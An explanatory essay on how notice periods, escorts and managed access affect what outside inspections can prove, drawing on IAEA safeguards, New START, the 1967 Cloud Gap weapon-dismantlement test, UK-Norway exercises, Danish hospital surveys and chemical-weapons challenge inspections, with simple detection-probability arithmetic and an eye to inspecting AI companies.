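# Access, escort and notice conditions in outside inspections of restricted research facilities

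## What an inspection can prove, and how notice, escorts and access change it

In an on-site inspection, outsiders visit a facility to check a claim about what goes on inside it. Governments use these inspections mostly in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has run them since its founding in 1957. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, described in *Disarmament Forum* (1999), a journal of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, how the practice spread after the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests adopted it in the 1990s. Researchers have recently extended the idea to AI. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari,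 2026) reviews 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties for features an AI inspectorate might borrow.

Inspections everywhere face the same difficulty because the host (the state, laboratory or company whose facility it is) usually has secrets it is entitled to keep. At a missile base these include the design of the warheads, at a drug company the production process, and at an AI company the code and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Inspectors who saw everything could settle most doubts, but they would also learn the secrets, so the host bargains over what they may do. The people who want the answer, whether a rival government, a parliament or the public, are not in the building and will mostly never see the evidence. They get only a conclusion, and how far they can trust it depends a great deal on what the host and the inspectors agreed beforehand.

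### Notice, escorts and managed access

Notice is the time between the host learning which place the inspectors will visit and the inspectors entering it. A host that knows only when a team will arrive has less warning, because it still has to guess where the team will go. For routine inspections under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, though it may make some of these visits without notice.

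An escort is a person whom the host appoints to accompany the inspectors, for their safety, to protect secrets, or to watch them. An escort who sits in on interviews, or who reports on what staff say, is a minder. The same person can be both, and an escort who helps the inspectors by finding the right key quickly may still keep staff from telling them anything useful.

Managed access is entry under agreed limits that protect secrets, such as a cloth over equipment, a locked room or a rule about where inspectors may take samples. The IAEA lets a state ask for such limits to guard information that would help others build weapons, for safety and physical security, or for commercial reasons. The limits must not stop inspectors from doing what they need to do to give "credible assurance" that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The two sides end up arguing about whether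 a particular limit meets that condition.

Inspectors can have some kinds of access without others. They may be able to enter every part of a building but have no right to read its files. They may be able to read the files but not interview the technician who wrote them, or interview the technician but not take samples or copies. The right to publish is also separate. If the host controls the report, its audience may never learn of a violation that the inspectors clearly saw.

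Treaties and companies have combined notice, escort and access conditions in many ways. Some treaties let one member request a challenge inspection of a place it suspects in another. Some nuclear agreements provide for complementary access, which is short-notice entry beyond the routine visits. In a few trials, the organisers varied access or notice to see what difference it made.

### Declared items and missing ones

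Suppose a host declares that a particular missile carries four warheads. Inspectors can check this by asking to see the missile and counting the warheads. But if the host also declares that it has no other missiles, the inspectors have no specific object to examine, and in principle they would have to visit every place where a missile could be.

Writing in UNIDIR's journal, Rich Hooper, a former planning director in the IAEA's safeguards department, described the same gap as one between the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations. He compared traditional nuclear safeguards to a financial audit. Plant operators record receipts, shipments and periodic stocktakings of their nuclear material, and inspectors check these accounts against what is physically there. The IAEA carried out 2,499 inspections at 670 facilities in 1997, most of them of this kind. This method is good for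 catching false entries but not for finding a plant the state never declared, because the accounts have no entries for it.

ElBaradei thought inspections could prove even less. He said an inspection can confirm that nothing irregular appears to be happening at one location at one moment, but that nobody can infer a state's overall compliance from that alone. He said experience in Iraq and North Korea had made this clear.

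Research is harder to check than a stockpile, for a few reasons that tend to come together. One is size. An arsenal takes up space, needs guards and trucks, and stays put for years; a research project may need one bench, or a share of some computers that spend the rest of the week on something else. Research also leaves less behind. Once an experiment is over, what remains may be a notebook, some files and what the staff remember, and a host can remove the first two in an afternoon. (Nuclear work is a partial exception. Particles of uranium and plutonium cling to surfaces, which is why nuclear inspectors carry swabs.)

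Inspections are also limited by dual use, where the same equipment can serve harmless and harmful ends. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips that can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors looking for sarin check whether it is present, but inspectors examining the cluster have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which some older inspection procedures never required. Even with full access to the right room and screen, an inspector might still not know whether the agreement forbids what they are seeing.

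### What a clean inspection does to a suspicion

A clean inspection is one that finds no sign of a violation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a clean inspection should reduce someone's initial suspicion.

Call the chance that an inspection would find a violation, if there were one, the detection probability, or *d*. If the host is cheating, the inspection still comes back clean with probability 1 − *d*. If the host is honest, and the inspectors never raise false alarms, it comes back clean every time. The ratio of the two is what a clean result does to the odds:

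odds of a violation afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − *d*)

A tour of the canteen has a *d* of zero and leaves the odds exactly where they were, however many officials go on it. A perfect search has a *d* of one and wipes the suspicion out. (If honest hosts do sometimes trip an alarm, with probability *f*, the multiplier becomes (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), which is a bit closer to one, so a clean result is worth slightly less.)

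An inspection exposes a violation only if the incriminating place is open to the inspectors, traces survive the notice period, the inspectors recognise what they are looking at, and they are allowed to report it. The probability that all this happens, *d*, is the product of the probabilities of the four steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded.

In an invented but plausible example, the chance is 0.8 that the place is open to inspectors, 0.5 that traces survive, 0.7 that the inspectors recognise them and 0.9 that they may report them. None of these numbers is very low, but multiplied together they give only about a 0.25 chance that the inspection would reveal a violation. Someone who started with a 20% suspicion of the host has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the inspection finds nothing, multiplying those odds by 0.75 (1 − 0.25) gives about 0.19, so the suspicion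 falls only to roughly 16%.

The table changes one of the four numbers at a time.

| Change | *d* | Suspicion after a clean inspection, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9) | 0.25 | 15.8% |
| Traces survive with probability 0.95 | 0.48 | 11.5% |
| Every place is open | 0.32 | 14.6% |
| Inspectors recognise traces with probability 0.95 | 0.34 | 14.1% |
| Inspectors may report everything | 0.28 | 15.3% |

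Cutting the notice raises *d* by far the most, but only because survival of traces was the weakest factor, and *d* can never be larger than its smallest factor. Where the evidence is durable and the inspectors lack expertise, a surprise visit raises *d* very little, while better inspectors raise it a lot. This could easily be the case at an AI company. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on the most advanced models, so the people best able to recognise a violation are expensive to hire as inspectors.

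The reporting factor affects what readers can conclude from an inspection, but not what the inspectors can. Suppose the host can strike out most of what it dislikes, so that the chance of a discovery reaching the public is 0.3 instead of 0.9. Inspectors who find nothing can still lower their estimate from 20% to about 15%, because they know what they saw. A reader of the published report should lower it only to nearly 19%, since the report could also look clean because the host censored a discovery.

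Repeated inspections help, up to a point. Five clean inspections in a row, each with an independent 0.25 chance of detection, would lower the 20% suspicion to about 5.5%. But inspections are rarely independent, because a building that is off limits on the first visit will probably be off limits on the fifth. If access to the location of a violation, which has a probability of 0.8, is the same on every visit and only the other factors vary, five clean inspections lower the suspicion to 7.4%. No number of clean inspections can lower it below 4.8%, because there is a one in five chance that a violation is somewhere inspectors may never go.

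Even 0.8 may be too high. A host with something to hide decides what goes in the rooms it keeps closed, so opening 80% of its floor space does not give inspectors an 80% chance that the incriminating room is open.

### Sampling, and rooms the host may close

The same point comes out more sharply when inspectors cannot look everywhere and choose rooms at random. Say that a site has *N* rooms, that *k* of them contain something incriminating, that the inspectors enter *n*, and that they will recognise the evidence if they see it. The chance that they hit at least one incriminating room is

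1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible selections that happen to miss every incriminating room.

If 3 of 100 rooms are incriminating and inspectors choose 10 at random, the chance that they miss all 3 is (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98), or about 0.73. They therefore have about a 27% chance of finding at least one. They would need to inspect 21 rooms for a better-than-even chance and 54 for a 90% chance.

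If the host may close any 5 rooms by citing trade secrets, with no further explanation, it can close the 3 incriminating rooms and 2 others to disguise its choice. The chance of detection then falls to zero, even if the inspectors search all 95 remaining rooms. Even 2 closures could leave a single incriminating room among 98 and cut the chance of detection to about 10%.

Closing rooms lowers the chance of detection because the host chooses which ones to close. If a lottery picked the 5 closed rooms, the inspectors' 10 would still be a random draw from the original 100 and the detection chance would stay at 27%. This suggests that the host could protect secrets with less loss of detection by naming its closed rooms long before anyone had a reason to hide things in them, or by offering a substitute for entry, such as a look from the doorway. The second option resembles IAEA rules on complementary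 access, which require a state that cannot provide access to certain places to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means or at adjacent locations.

Random selection also depends on timing. If the host learns the ten room numbers a day ahead, it can prepare those rooms, which defeats the purpose of a random draw. The host should therefore commit to its declaration before the inspectors choose what to check. At some nuclear fuel plants, operators send their operating data to an IAEA "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on a random date, when the operator has already declared what they should find. The agency also inspects some plants simultaneously, or nearly so, to keep hosts from lending material from one plant to another so that it is counted twice.

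### New START: freezing the site instead of surprising it

Inspectors can't easily arrive unannounced at a nuclear missile base in another country, because they need visas, an aircraft, permission to land and someone to drive them. The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and Russia, or New START, addressed this problem by barring the host from moving items once it knew where the inspectors were going.

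New START entered into force on 5 February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Satellites can watch silos and submarines, but they cannot easily count the warheads under a missile's nose, where there may be several. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the inspections provided information that satellites and other national means could not supply on their own. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads sat on each deployed missile there, and the inspectors then picked one missile to check.

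At least 32 hours before landing, the inspecting side announced that a team was coming to one of the host's two points of entry, each of which served a fixed list of bases. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base. The host then had up to 24 hours to deliver the team there. This gave the host about a day's notice, in the sense used above, which is ample time to unload a few warheads.

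The freeze closed most of that gap. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host had to begin the freeze at the named base no later than one hour after the time for naming it. From then on, the host could not take away missiles, mobile launchers or bombers, nor any container, closed vehicle or covered object big enough to hide an item subject to inspection. It also could not open closed silo doors or submarine hatches, begin any work to install or remove warheads, or send submarines out of the mapped waters or into dry dock. Once the team arrived, mobile launchers and submarines also had to stay where they were within the site. When the inspectors picked the launcher they wanted to see, the freeze ended for everything else but stayed on that launcher until they reached it.

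So the host knew for a day which base would be inspected but could use only the first hour, and it didn't learn which missile it would have to open until the inspectors were on the base and had its declaration. In the earlier arithmetic, a freeze that both sides respect raises the survival of traces from about 0.5 towards 0.95, without requiring unannounced inspections.

The freeze had weaknesses. It made an exception for emergencies involving a missile, launcher, submarine or bomber. Where a facility had several separate inspection sites, the freeze did not cover the roads between them, so a container on such a road became subject to it only on reaching a site. Someone also had to notice if the host cheated in the hours before the team arrived. But loading or unloading a ballistic missile is slow, heavy work, and the other side has some chance of seeing it from above. The rule against removing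 anything "large enough" to contain a missile works because missiles are large. At a research laboratory, the same rule would let someone carry out a flask or a hard drive under a coat.

The treaty's rules for managed access were equally precise. The host could prepare the missile's front section out of the inspectors' sight, but the inspectors could check that the vehicles and structures used held no spare warheads. If an object on the front section looked like a warhead and the host said it was not nuclear, the two sides settled the question with a neutron detector, which the escort held at a point the inspectors chose. The escort first took two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile and averaged them, and the two sides set a threshold at that average plus four times its square root. An average of 100 counts, for example, gives a threshold of 140. For random counts, the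 square root is roughly the standard deviation, so a non-nuclear object would almost never exceed the threshold by chance. This is about as close as a real procedure comes to the no-false-alarms assumption, and the host revealed nothing about its warheads except whether a particular object was one.

New START inspectors had very little of the access described earlier. They could enter specified places, but they could speak to the base's personnel only through the escort, and they took no material samples. They could not use their own cameras. If a question about an object remained unresolved, the escort photographed it from an angle both sides had agreed on. Inspectors could not publicly disclose what they had learned unless both governments consented, though their own government received the full report, and either side could add a written complaint about the other's conduct. These limits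 were tolerable because the host had made a narrow claim, that a particular missile carried a particular number of warheads, and one look could prove it wrong.

A single missile is also a small sample. If a base had 50 missiles and 5 carried more warheads than the host declared, one random pick would have a 10% chance of finding one of the five. The treaty allowed up to ten such inspections a year, and ten picks with the same odds would have about a 65% chance of exposing the cheating. If only 1 missile in 50 were overloaded, ten picks would catch it about 18% of the time. The inspections were therefore much better suited to catching a big fraud than a small one. The State Department also counted the risk of exposure during an inspection as a deterrent to false declarations. That deterrent gives outsiders reason to be less suspicious even before any inspection takes place.

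The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections of each other's forces under New START in the nine years to April 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020). The pandemic then stopped inspections, and each side held only 2 of its 18 permitted inspections in 2020, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The pause was supposed to last until 1 May 2020 but continued after that date. From 2022 Russia failed to allow American inspections on its territory, which Washington considered a breach of the treaty. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the agreement. The United States responded with measures that included revoking the visas of Russian inspectors, the State Department (2023) announced.

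This left American analysts with satellites and intelligence but no inspections, data exchanges or notifications of missile movements, and their judgments became less precise. For 2024 the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but it could not say whether Russia had stayed under the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. It judged that Russia had probably been close to that limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty, but called them uniquely valuable for answering the question. Because the inspections, declarations and notifications all stopped, it is impossible to tell from this episode how much of the loss was due to the end of inspections alone.

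New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty replaced it. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament six days later that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. The right to go to a base, choose a missile and count its warheads had ended with the treaty.

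## Experiments with access and notice at weapon plants and hospitals

New START inspectors counted warheads but never had to establish that a warhead was real. Inspectors under a treaty to destroy warheads would have to, because a host could hand over dummies and keep the weapons. In 1967 the United States tested such an inspection, using its own officers as inspectors and fake warheads to try to deceive them. Britain and Norway rehearsed a similar inspection between 2008 and 2010, and Danish researchers later tested surprise visits in hospitals. In all three experiments the organisers chose the conditions deliberately, which rarely happens in a real inspection.

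### Real and fake bombs at four American plants

The United States had offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000, with each side taking the material from weapons it destroyed under inspection. It wanted to know beforehand whether the inspected destruction would be convincing and how many design secrets it would reveal. Project Cloud Gap tested this from June to October 1967 in Field Test FT-34. The Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* describes the project as a joint effort of the Defense Department and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) is the declassified final report on the test.

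No single plant could do all the work. Pantex in Texas took the weapons apart, Rocky Flats in Colorado recovered the plutonium, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee recovered the uranium, and Paducah in Kentucky disposed of casings and other non-nuclear parts. Over the summer the plants processed 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, in four identical batches of 18. The 26 inspectors were military officers (one of them retired) with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry, and they worked in teams of two or four. They toured the buildings, examined each weapon on arrival, watched the explosives burn and checked the metal recovered at the end, but they did not see the disassembly itself.

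The teams had different levels of access to the weapons. At the lowest level, A1, they could weigh a weapon and measure it from the outside while heavy tape covered its markings and access doors. At A2 they could also look in through the open doors and run a Geiger counter over the surface. A3 added photographs, neutron counters and gamma spectrometers, which help identify the radioactive material inside. At A4 the teams also studied X-ray plates.

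The organisers built four kinds of fake weapon, each containing some fissile material. One was a practice bomb, nearly empty except for a ball of plutonium in the nose, and they expected teams to identify it as a fake as soon as the doors were opened. They expected the gamma spectrometer to expose a dummy artillery shell and the X-rays to expose a modified training bomb. The last was a training warhead from the Hawk anti-aircraft missile with a mock nuclear device inside, which they thought would pass as real at every level of access.

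| Access | Fakes caught | Real weapons called fake | Classified items exposed | Suspicion after a team accepts a weapon, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: outside only | 3% | 15% | 34 | 22% |
| A2: open doors, Geiger counter | 40% | 10% | 41 | 14% |
| A3: cameras, neutron and gamma instruments | 53% | 8% | 60 | 11% |
| A4: X-ray plates | 62% | 5% | 112 | 9% |

Teams mistook fakes for real weapons 97% of the time at the lowest level and still did so 38% of the time with X-rays. The last column applies the earlier odds formula to these rates, including its correction for false alarms. Suspicion rises slightly at A1 because those teams rejected real weapons more often than fake ones. The agency thought many of the calls at this level were guesses. The samples are also small, as the percentages match 1, 13, 17 and 20 fakes caught out of 32. At A3, two-person teams caught 31% of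 the fakes, while four-person teams caught 75%.

A real cheat would probably be caught less often than the table shows, because the catch rates depend on the mix of fakes. The organisers chose the mix so that each increase in access should expose one more kind. A host serious about deceiving inspectors would leave out the practice bomb and send only its equivalent of the Hawk.

Five teams from the nuclear weapons laboratories did no better than the officers when the agency gave them the same information on paper. They caught 8%, 23%, 23% and 58% of the fakes at the four levels. The agency then gave them the details of a fifth level, with complete access to the disassembly, that nobody had tried in the field, and all their judgments were correct. Even then, some of the experts were only 99% sure that the real weapons would explode with full force.

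The secrets did not leak quite where one would expect. Of the 34 classified items exposed at the lowest level, only 2 came from examining the weapons, and 21 came from walking around the buildings. Shipping containers gave away the dimensions of nuclear parts, and tools made for one weapon gave away its shape. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a work area, and its analysis revealed something classified too. The plants had made no attempt to hide any of this. The agency estimated that a purpose-built facility with universal tools and clean floors would cut the 34 items to 1. At the X-ray level it would only cut 112 to 59, because nearly all of those were in the X-ray plates. (These totals count an item again when it turned up in a second place. Without the repeats, the highest level exposed 60 different items and the lowest 33.)

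After the test, the agency asked a panel of weapons experts to score how useful the information would be to a foreign country. A3 scored 27 and A4 scored 97, while the share of correct calls, averaged over the officers and the laboratory teams, rose only from 71% to 80%. Complete access scored 445. The Geiger counter and the open doors scored only 18, and 67% of calls were still correct. But the staff of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, disagreed that this revealed little. Their memo to the commissioners, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1967), said that even a portable Geiger counter had revealed extremely sensitive design information, particularly about some of the thermonuclear weapons.

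The inspectors did much worse in the laboratories, where they had to check the purity of the uranium and plutonium. The host cheated on 187 sample operations, and the inspectors caught it 7 times, or about 4%. At Oak Ridge someone adjusted the mass spectrometer by remote control so that the uranium seemed to contain 2% more uranium-235, the fissile isotope, than it did. In a later round the technicians hid a second filament, coated with a different sample, in the instrument and switched to it after the inspectors had put in their own. Most of the 7 catches came from a breakdown or a slip. One technician, not realizing what it meant, mentioned in front of the inspectors that somebody had changed a part the night before.

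Three professional scientists from the company that ran Oak Ridge then faced 12 of these tricks and detected none of them. Whether a team ran the analysis itself or only watched also made little difference, because the host controlled the equipment either way. The agency concluded that inspectors need their own laboratory.

The commission's staff had doubted the value of the test, partly because the government had decided that it would not matter whether the weapons were real so long as the promised uranium and plutonium went to peaceful uses. Inspectors would then need to check the amount of uranium, which was what the host could most easily fake. Specialists thought a host could overstate the uranium-235 by about 5% before skilled analysts would probably notice. On a transfer of 60,000 kilograms, that would leave the other side nearly 3,000 kilograms short. Weighing everything in and out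 did not solve the problem. The largest discrepancy the inspectors recorded was 800 pounds, which was about 3% of the weight of a batch but equal to 93% of all the fissile material recovered from a batch.

FT-34 is still unusually good evidence about a deceptive host, because the deception was real and the organisers knew the correct answers. Different teams also had different access to the same kinds of weapon, so the effect of access is easier to isolate than at OpenAI in 2026, where access grew over three visits. FT-34 provides no evidence about the effect of notice, because the plants knew the schedule throughout.

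### Norway plays a nuclear power

In the UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, the two countries studied whether a country without nuclear weapons could help check that another had dismantled some of its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to pass on weapon designs and Norway to seek them, so the countries swapped roles for the first two exercises. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power with ten "Odin" bombs and a mock weapons laboratory, and the British played inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". The swap also let each side experience the other's problem. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The two governments described the main exercise, a week of inspections in June 2009, in *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010).

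Torland's staff checked the inspectors' identities, took away their phones and watches and searched them with a metal detector. Escorts and guards then kept them to agreed areas. The hosts covered any object whose shape might reveal sensitive information, a practice called shrouding, and marked off zones the inspectors could not enter. They handed out numbered notepads at the entrance and read the notes as the inspectors left. Inside the high-security area, the hosts supplied all the instruments and took the measurements themselves while the inspectors watched.

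To check the bomb without learning its design, the inspectors used an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object but shows only whether it passed. The British-Norwegian version connected a gamma-ray detector to a box of electronics. The box showed a green light if the rays matched the declared material and a red light if they did not, then deleted the data. An inspector who sees only a light has to trust the box, and FT-34 shows why that is a problem. The two countries therefore designed and built it together from standard parts, and a host could swap out any module on request so that the inspectors could take the original away and examine it. They did not carry out these checks during the exercise.

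The light came on green all four times. Between uses, the inspectors tracked the object with seals containing glitter, whose random pattern is hard to copy, and compared photographs of the glitter to check whether anyone had replaced a seal. At the end they were highly confident that the object Torland had presented was not swapped during the process. They could not confirm that it had been an Odin bomb to begin with, which the initiative calls the initialisation problem. The green light showed that the right kind of radioactive material was present, and Torland's redacted paperwork was consistent with its account, but both could also have been true of a well-made fake.

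There were smaller weaknesses as well. The hosts needed some of the shrouded tools during the dismantling, so the inspectors could not seal those tools, and a cover might have hidden a shielded container for smuggling material out. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. The same host staff had to guard and help the inspectors, who at times outnumbered them, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. This shortage of escorts put the host's secrets at risk, but if a building can hold only a limited number of people, adding escorts leaves room for fewer inspectors.

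In December 2010 the exercise moved to a low-security building at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The British now acted as hosts and the Norwegians as inspectors, and the planners told the hosts to put security first and volunteer no information. According to the initiative's 2012 paper of the same title, the hosts refused to hand over maps, building plans or any details of how the weapon's container was made. They let in four inspectors at a time for at most 75 minutes, citing explosives and radiation safety, though they also wanted to make the visit easier to manage. The inspectors had understood "facility" to mean the room with the container, but the hosts had meant the whole building, so changing into protective clothing counted towards the limit and used up much of the 75 minutes.

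The Norwegian inspectors entered the room and saw the container. The hosts also made a useful concession by letting them pick seals at random from a selection, some to take away and test to destruction and others for the hosts to use. This selection method works only if nobody swaps the second set before it reaches the container, and both sides lost sight of that set at points along the way. The inspectors left unable to say what routes someone might use to divert material, and their confidence in the results was low compared with 2008 and 2009.

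The initiative concluded that a cooperative host raises inspectors' confidence. That is probably right, but the planners changed the site, the players and the purpose of the visit along with the host's attitude, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of cooperation. A more serious problem is that the initiative's accounts describe no attempt by either host to cheat, so nobody can tell whether the confident inspectors would have caught more than the unhappy ones. The two sides grew friendlier over the week in 2009, but a dishonest host could also be friendly and would have good reason to be.

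The organisers saw the problem and, with King's College London, set up a companion study in which students from six countries played the inspectors. The study defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as an expectation about the other side's motives, according to a third paper published under the initiative's name in 2015. The researchers controlled the technical information and the human factors separately, and used questionnaires, interviews and observation to see how each affected the students' verdicts. In one exercise, described in *Seminar on disarmament in Oslo* (Sahling 2014), students had to work out whether anyone had tampered with weapon components while the cameras were off, and to negotiate with British and Norwegian experts playing the operators. By 2015 there had been six exercises, and King's was still analysing the data. The initiative warned that inspectors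 may mistake trust in their hosts for confidence in the inspection.

By then the information barrier could work with real plutonium, and its developers had tried it on samples at Dounreay in Scotland. It tested whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold, a sign of weapons-grade material, without displaying the ratio. The developers still regarded it as a research tool, and it was still unclear how to interpret its result for an unknown object in a working facility.

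The 2015 paper also raised doubts about ad hoc visits. A host that has had no time to work out what it can safely show will cover up or close off more, so inspectors may get less access on a short-notice visit. None of the exercises measured how much access inspectors might lose this way, or what they might gain from surprise.

### Surprise visits to Danish hospitals

The gain from surprise is easier to measure in hospitals, because there are many of them and they are inspected often. Accreditation bodies usually set the date of a visit 6 to 12 months ahead, and critics complain that hospitals use the time to make themselves look better than they normally are. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues tested this in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), a cluster-randomised trial that randomly assigned whole hospitals, rather than wards or patients, to announced or unannounced visits.

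The researchers invited all 30 public hospitals in Denmark, and 23 took part. Each got a date for a closing meeting with its managers and assumed that the inspection would fall in the two days before it. The inspectors came then at 11 hospitals, but about three months early at the other 12. They worked in pairs, a doctor and a nurse, and judged each department they visited against 113 indicators on topics such as patient identification and the handling of medicines. The researchers expected the early visits to uncover more failings.

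Hospitals inspected without notice did not perform measurably worse than those given notice. Hospitals given notice fully met the standard in 96.5% of 7,683 measurements, and those inspected without notice did so in 96.0% of 8,519. The estimated difference was −0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.51 to 1.31). On six standards critical to patient safety, the difference was −0.78 points, also well within what chance could produce.

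The interval rules out the 5-point gap that the researchers designed the trial to detect, but not a smaller effect that would still matter. Announced hospitals fell short 3.5% of the time, and the interval allows for surprise visits finding failings up to about 6% of the time, an increase of more than two-thirds. The 16,202 measurements also provide less information than their number suggests, because results from the same hospital were much more alike than the researchers had assumed (a correlation of 0.11, against 0.01 in their plan).

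One possible reason for the result is that many failings in a hospital are hard to hide, even with months of warning. If a ward has skipped a safety check since the spring, the gaps run through hundreds of patient records, and to conceal them the managers would have to forge the records or get a lot of busy people to change their habits. But one nurse could clear a cupboard of expired drugs in an hour. A surprise visit would therefore help inspectors find the drugs but would hardly help them find the skipped checks. Small research projects are often easy to hide quickly, as the drugs are.

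The trial can't show that this explanation is right, because managers who knew the inspection date may not have prepared for it. The researchers had agreed not to publish the hospitals' results or let them affect accreditation, so these managers had no formal reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues raise this possibility but found no proof of it. If so, the trial compared two groups of hospitals that were both behaving normally. The lack of a penalty also means that the trial provides very little evidence about hosts that try to deceive inspectors. Testing that would require hospitals that face a real penalty and, preferably, have some known failings they could cover up before the inspection.

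However, an Australian pilot study cited by Ehlers and colleagues suggested that more organisations would fail if inspectors came at short notice. Australia ran a further trial in 2017 and then made short-notice assessment compulsory for all its hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*. The main American accreditor has made unannounced visits since 2006, partly to keep hospitals up to standard all year. The Danish trial could not have detected any such effect, because its hospitals all thought they knew when inspectors would come.

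## Chemical weapons inspections and Syria's military research centre

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the making, storing and use of chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague routinely visit plants and stores that member states have declared. The convention also includes a short-notice procedure, the challenge inspection, for hosts that may have a lot to hide, unlike the managers of the Danish hospitals. A member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused government has no legal right to refuse.

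Several governments have rehearsed challenge inspections, but none appears to have requested a real one. In Syria, the OPCW instead inspected a military research centre under a special order and found very little. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, its successor helped the inspectors search other sites, where dozens of chemical bombs and rockets were found.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

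The rules are in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The accusing government sends the OPCW a request that names the country, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member governments, has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. Stopping one takes a three-quarters majority, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Otherwise the OPCW names the site to the host at least 12 hours before the team lands.

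A site has more than twelve hours' notice in practice, because the inspectors still have to travel from the airport and get through the gate. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that escorts OPCW teams at American companies, listed the latest permitted times for each step in a bulletin, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). The table gives these times in hours from the team's landing, for a declared facility with an agreed boundary and for an undeclared site with a disputed one.

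| Step | Declared facility | Undeclared site, boundary disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Host learns the location | −12 | −12 |
| Team lands | 0 | 0 |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 | 12 |
| Team reaches the site and takes over the recording | 24 | 36 |
| Final boundary is fixed | 24 | 108 |
| Inspectors enter | 27 | 108 |
| Inspection ends | 111 | 192 |

The host may have 120 hours' notice at an undeclared site, compared with 39 hours at a declared facility. The longest delay is at the places where a secret weapons programme would most likely be. The negotiators had some reason for this, because an undeclared site may be a military base or a private firm that has never been inspected and has agreed no rules for inspections. The host may also hear of the inspection earlier than the table shows, since the request goes to 41 governments before the team sets out.

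Much of the delay comes from bargaining over the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. The accuser draws the first line, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the host objects, it has 24 hours after the team lands to propose another. The two sides then negotiate, first at the airport and then at the site. If they still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's line becomes final.

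The host of a challenge inspection can propose its own perimeter, but it must contain the whole area the accusing state requested. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law journal article, Greengarden expected that Syria would have proposed a much narrower perimeter, which the treaty would not have allowed. A wider perimeter could still help a host, because it keeps inspectors further from the suspect building while they wait and gives them more ground to search later. The host can also gain up to three days by disputing the perimeter.

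From 12 hours after the inspectors land, the host must record every vehicle that leaves the requested area, using logs, photographs or video, or let inspectors do it. When the team reaches the area, it takes over this monitoring, working from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. It can also take samples of air, soil and waste water there. Inspectors may search departing vehicles, within limits the host can set to protect secrets, but not people or the private cars they leave in.

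This is much weaker than the New START freeze, because Part X does not ban the host from moving things out. For the first 24 hours after the host learns the location, nobody has to record what leaves, and for up to 24 hours after that, the host may keep the record itself. A nerve agent production line would be hard to remove in that time without leaving obvious gaps, but anything small could be driven out on any of the five days. The host can also spend those days scrubbing floors and flushing pipes, although samples taken outside the fence might contain some of what it washes away.

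Once inside, the inspectors have 84 hours, including nights, unless the host agrees to more. The team may not include citizens of either the accusing or the accused country. The accuser can send an observer, who may talk to the accuser's embassy throughout, make recommendations to the team and hear what it is finding. The observer may go as far as the perimeter, but the host decides on any access beyond it. One reason a host might be strict about this, according to the American bulletin, is that the treaty's confidentiality rules do not bind the observer.

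Getting the team there in time could also be a problem. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the proceedings of an expert workshop, reports that most rehearsals had used about ten inspectors. The workshop's hypothetical inspection, of a 700-acre chemical complex, needed 30. The only two airlines flying to the country each had ten free seats a day, so the team could not all have arrived on the same day.

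### What the host may cover, and what it owes in return

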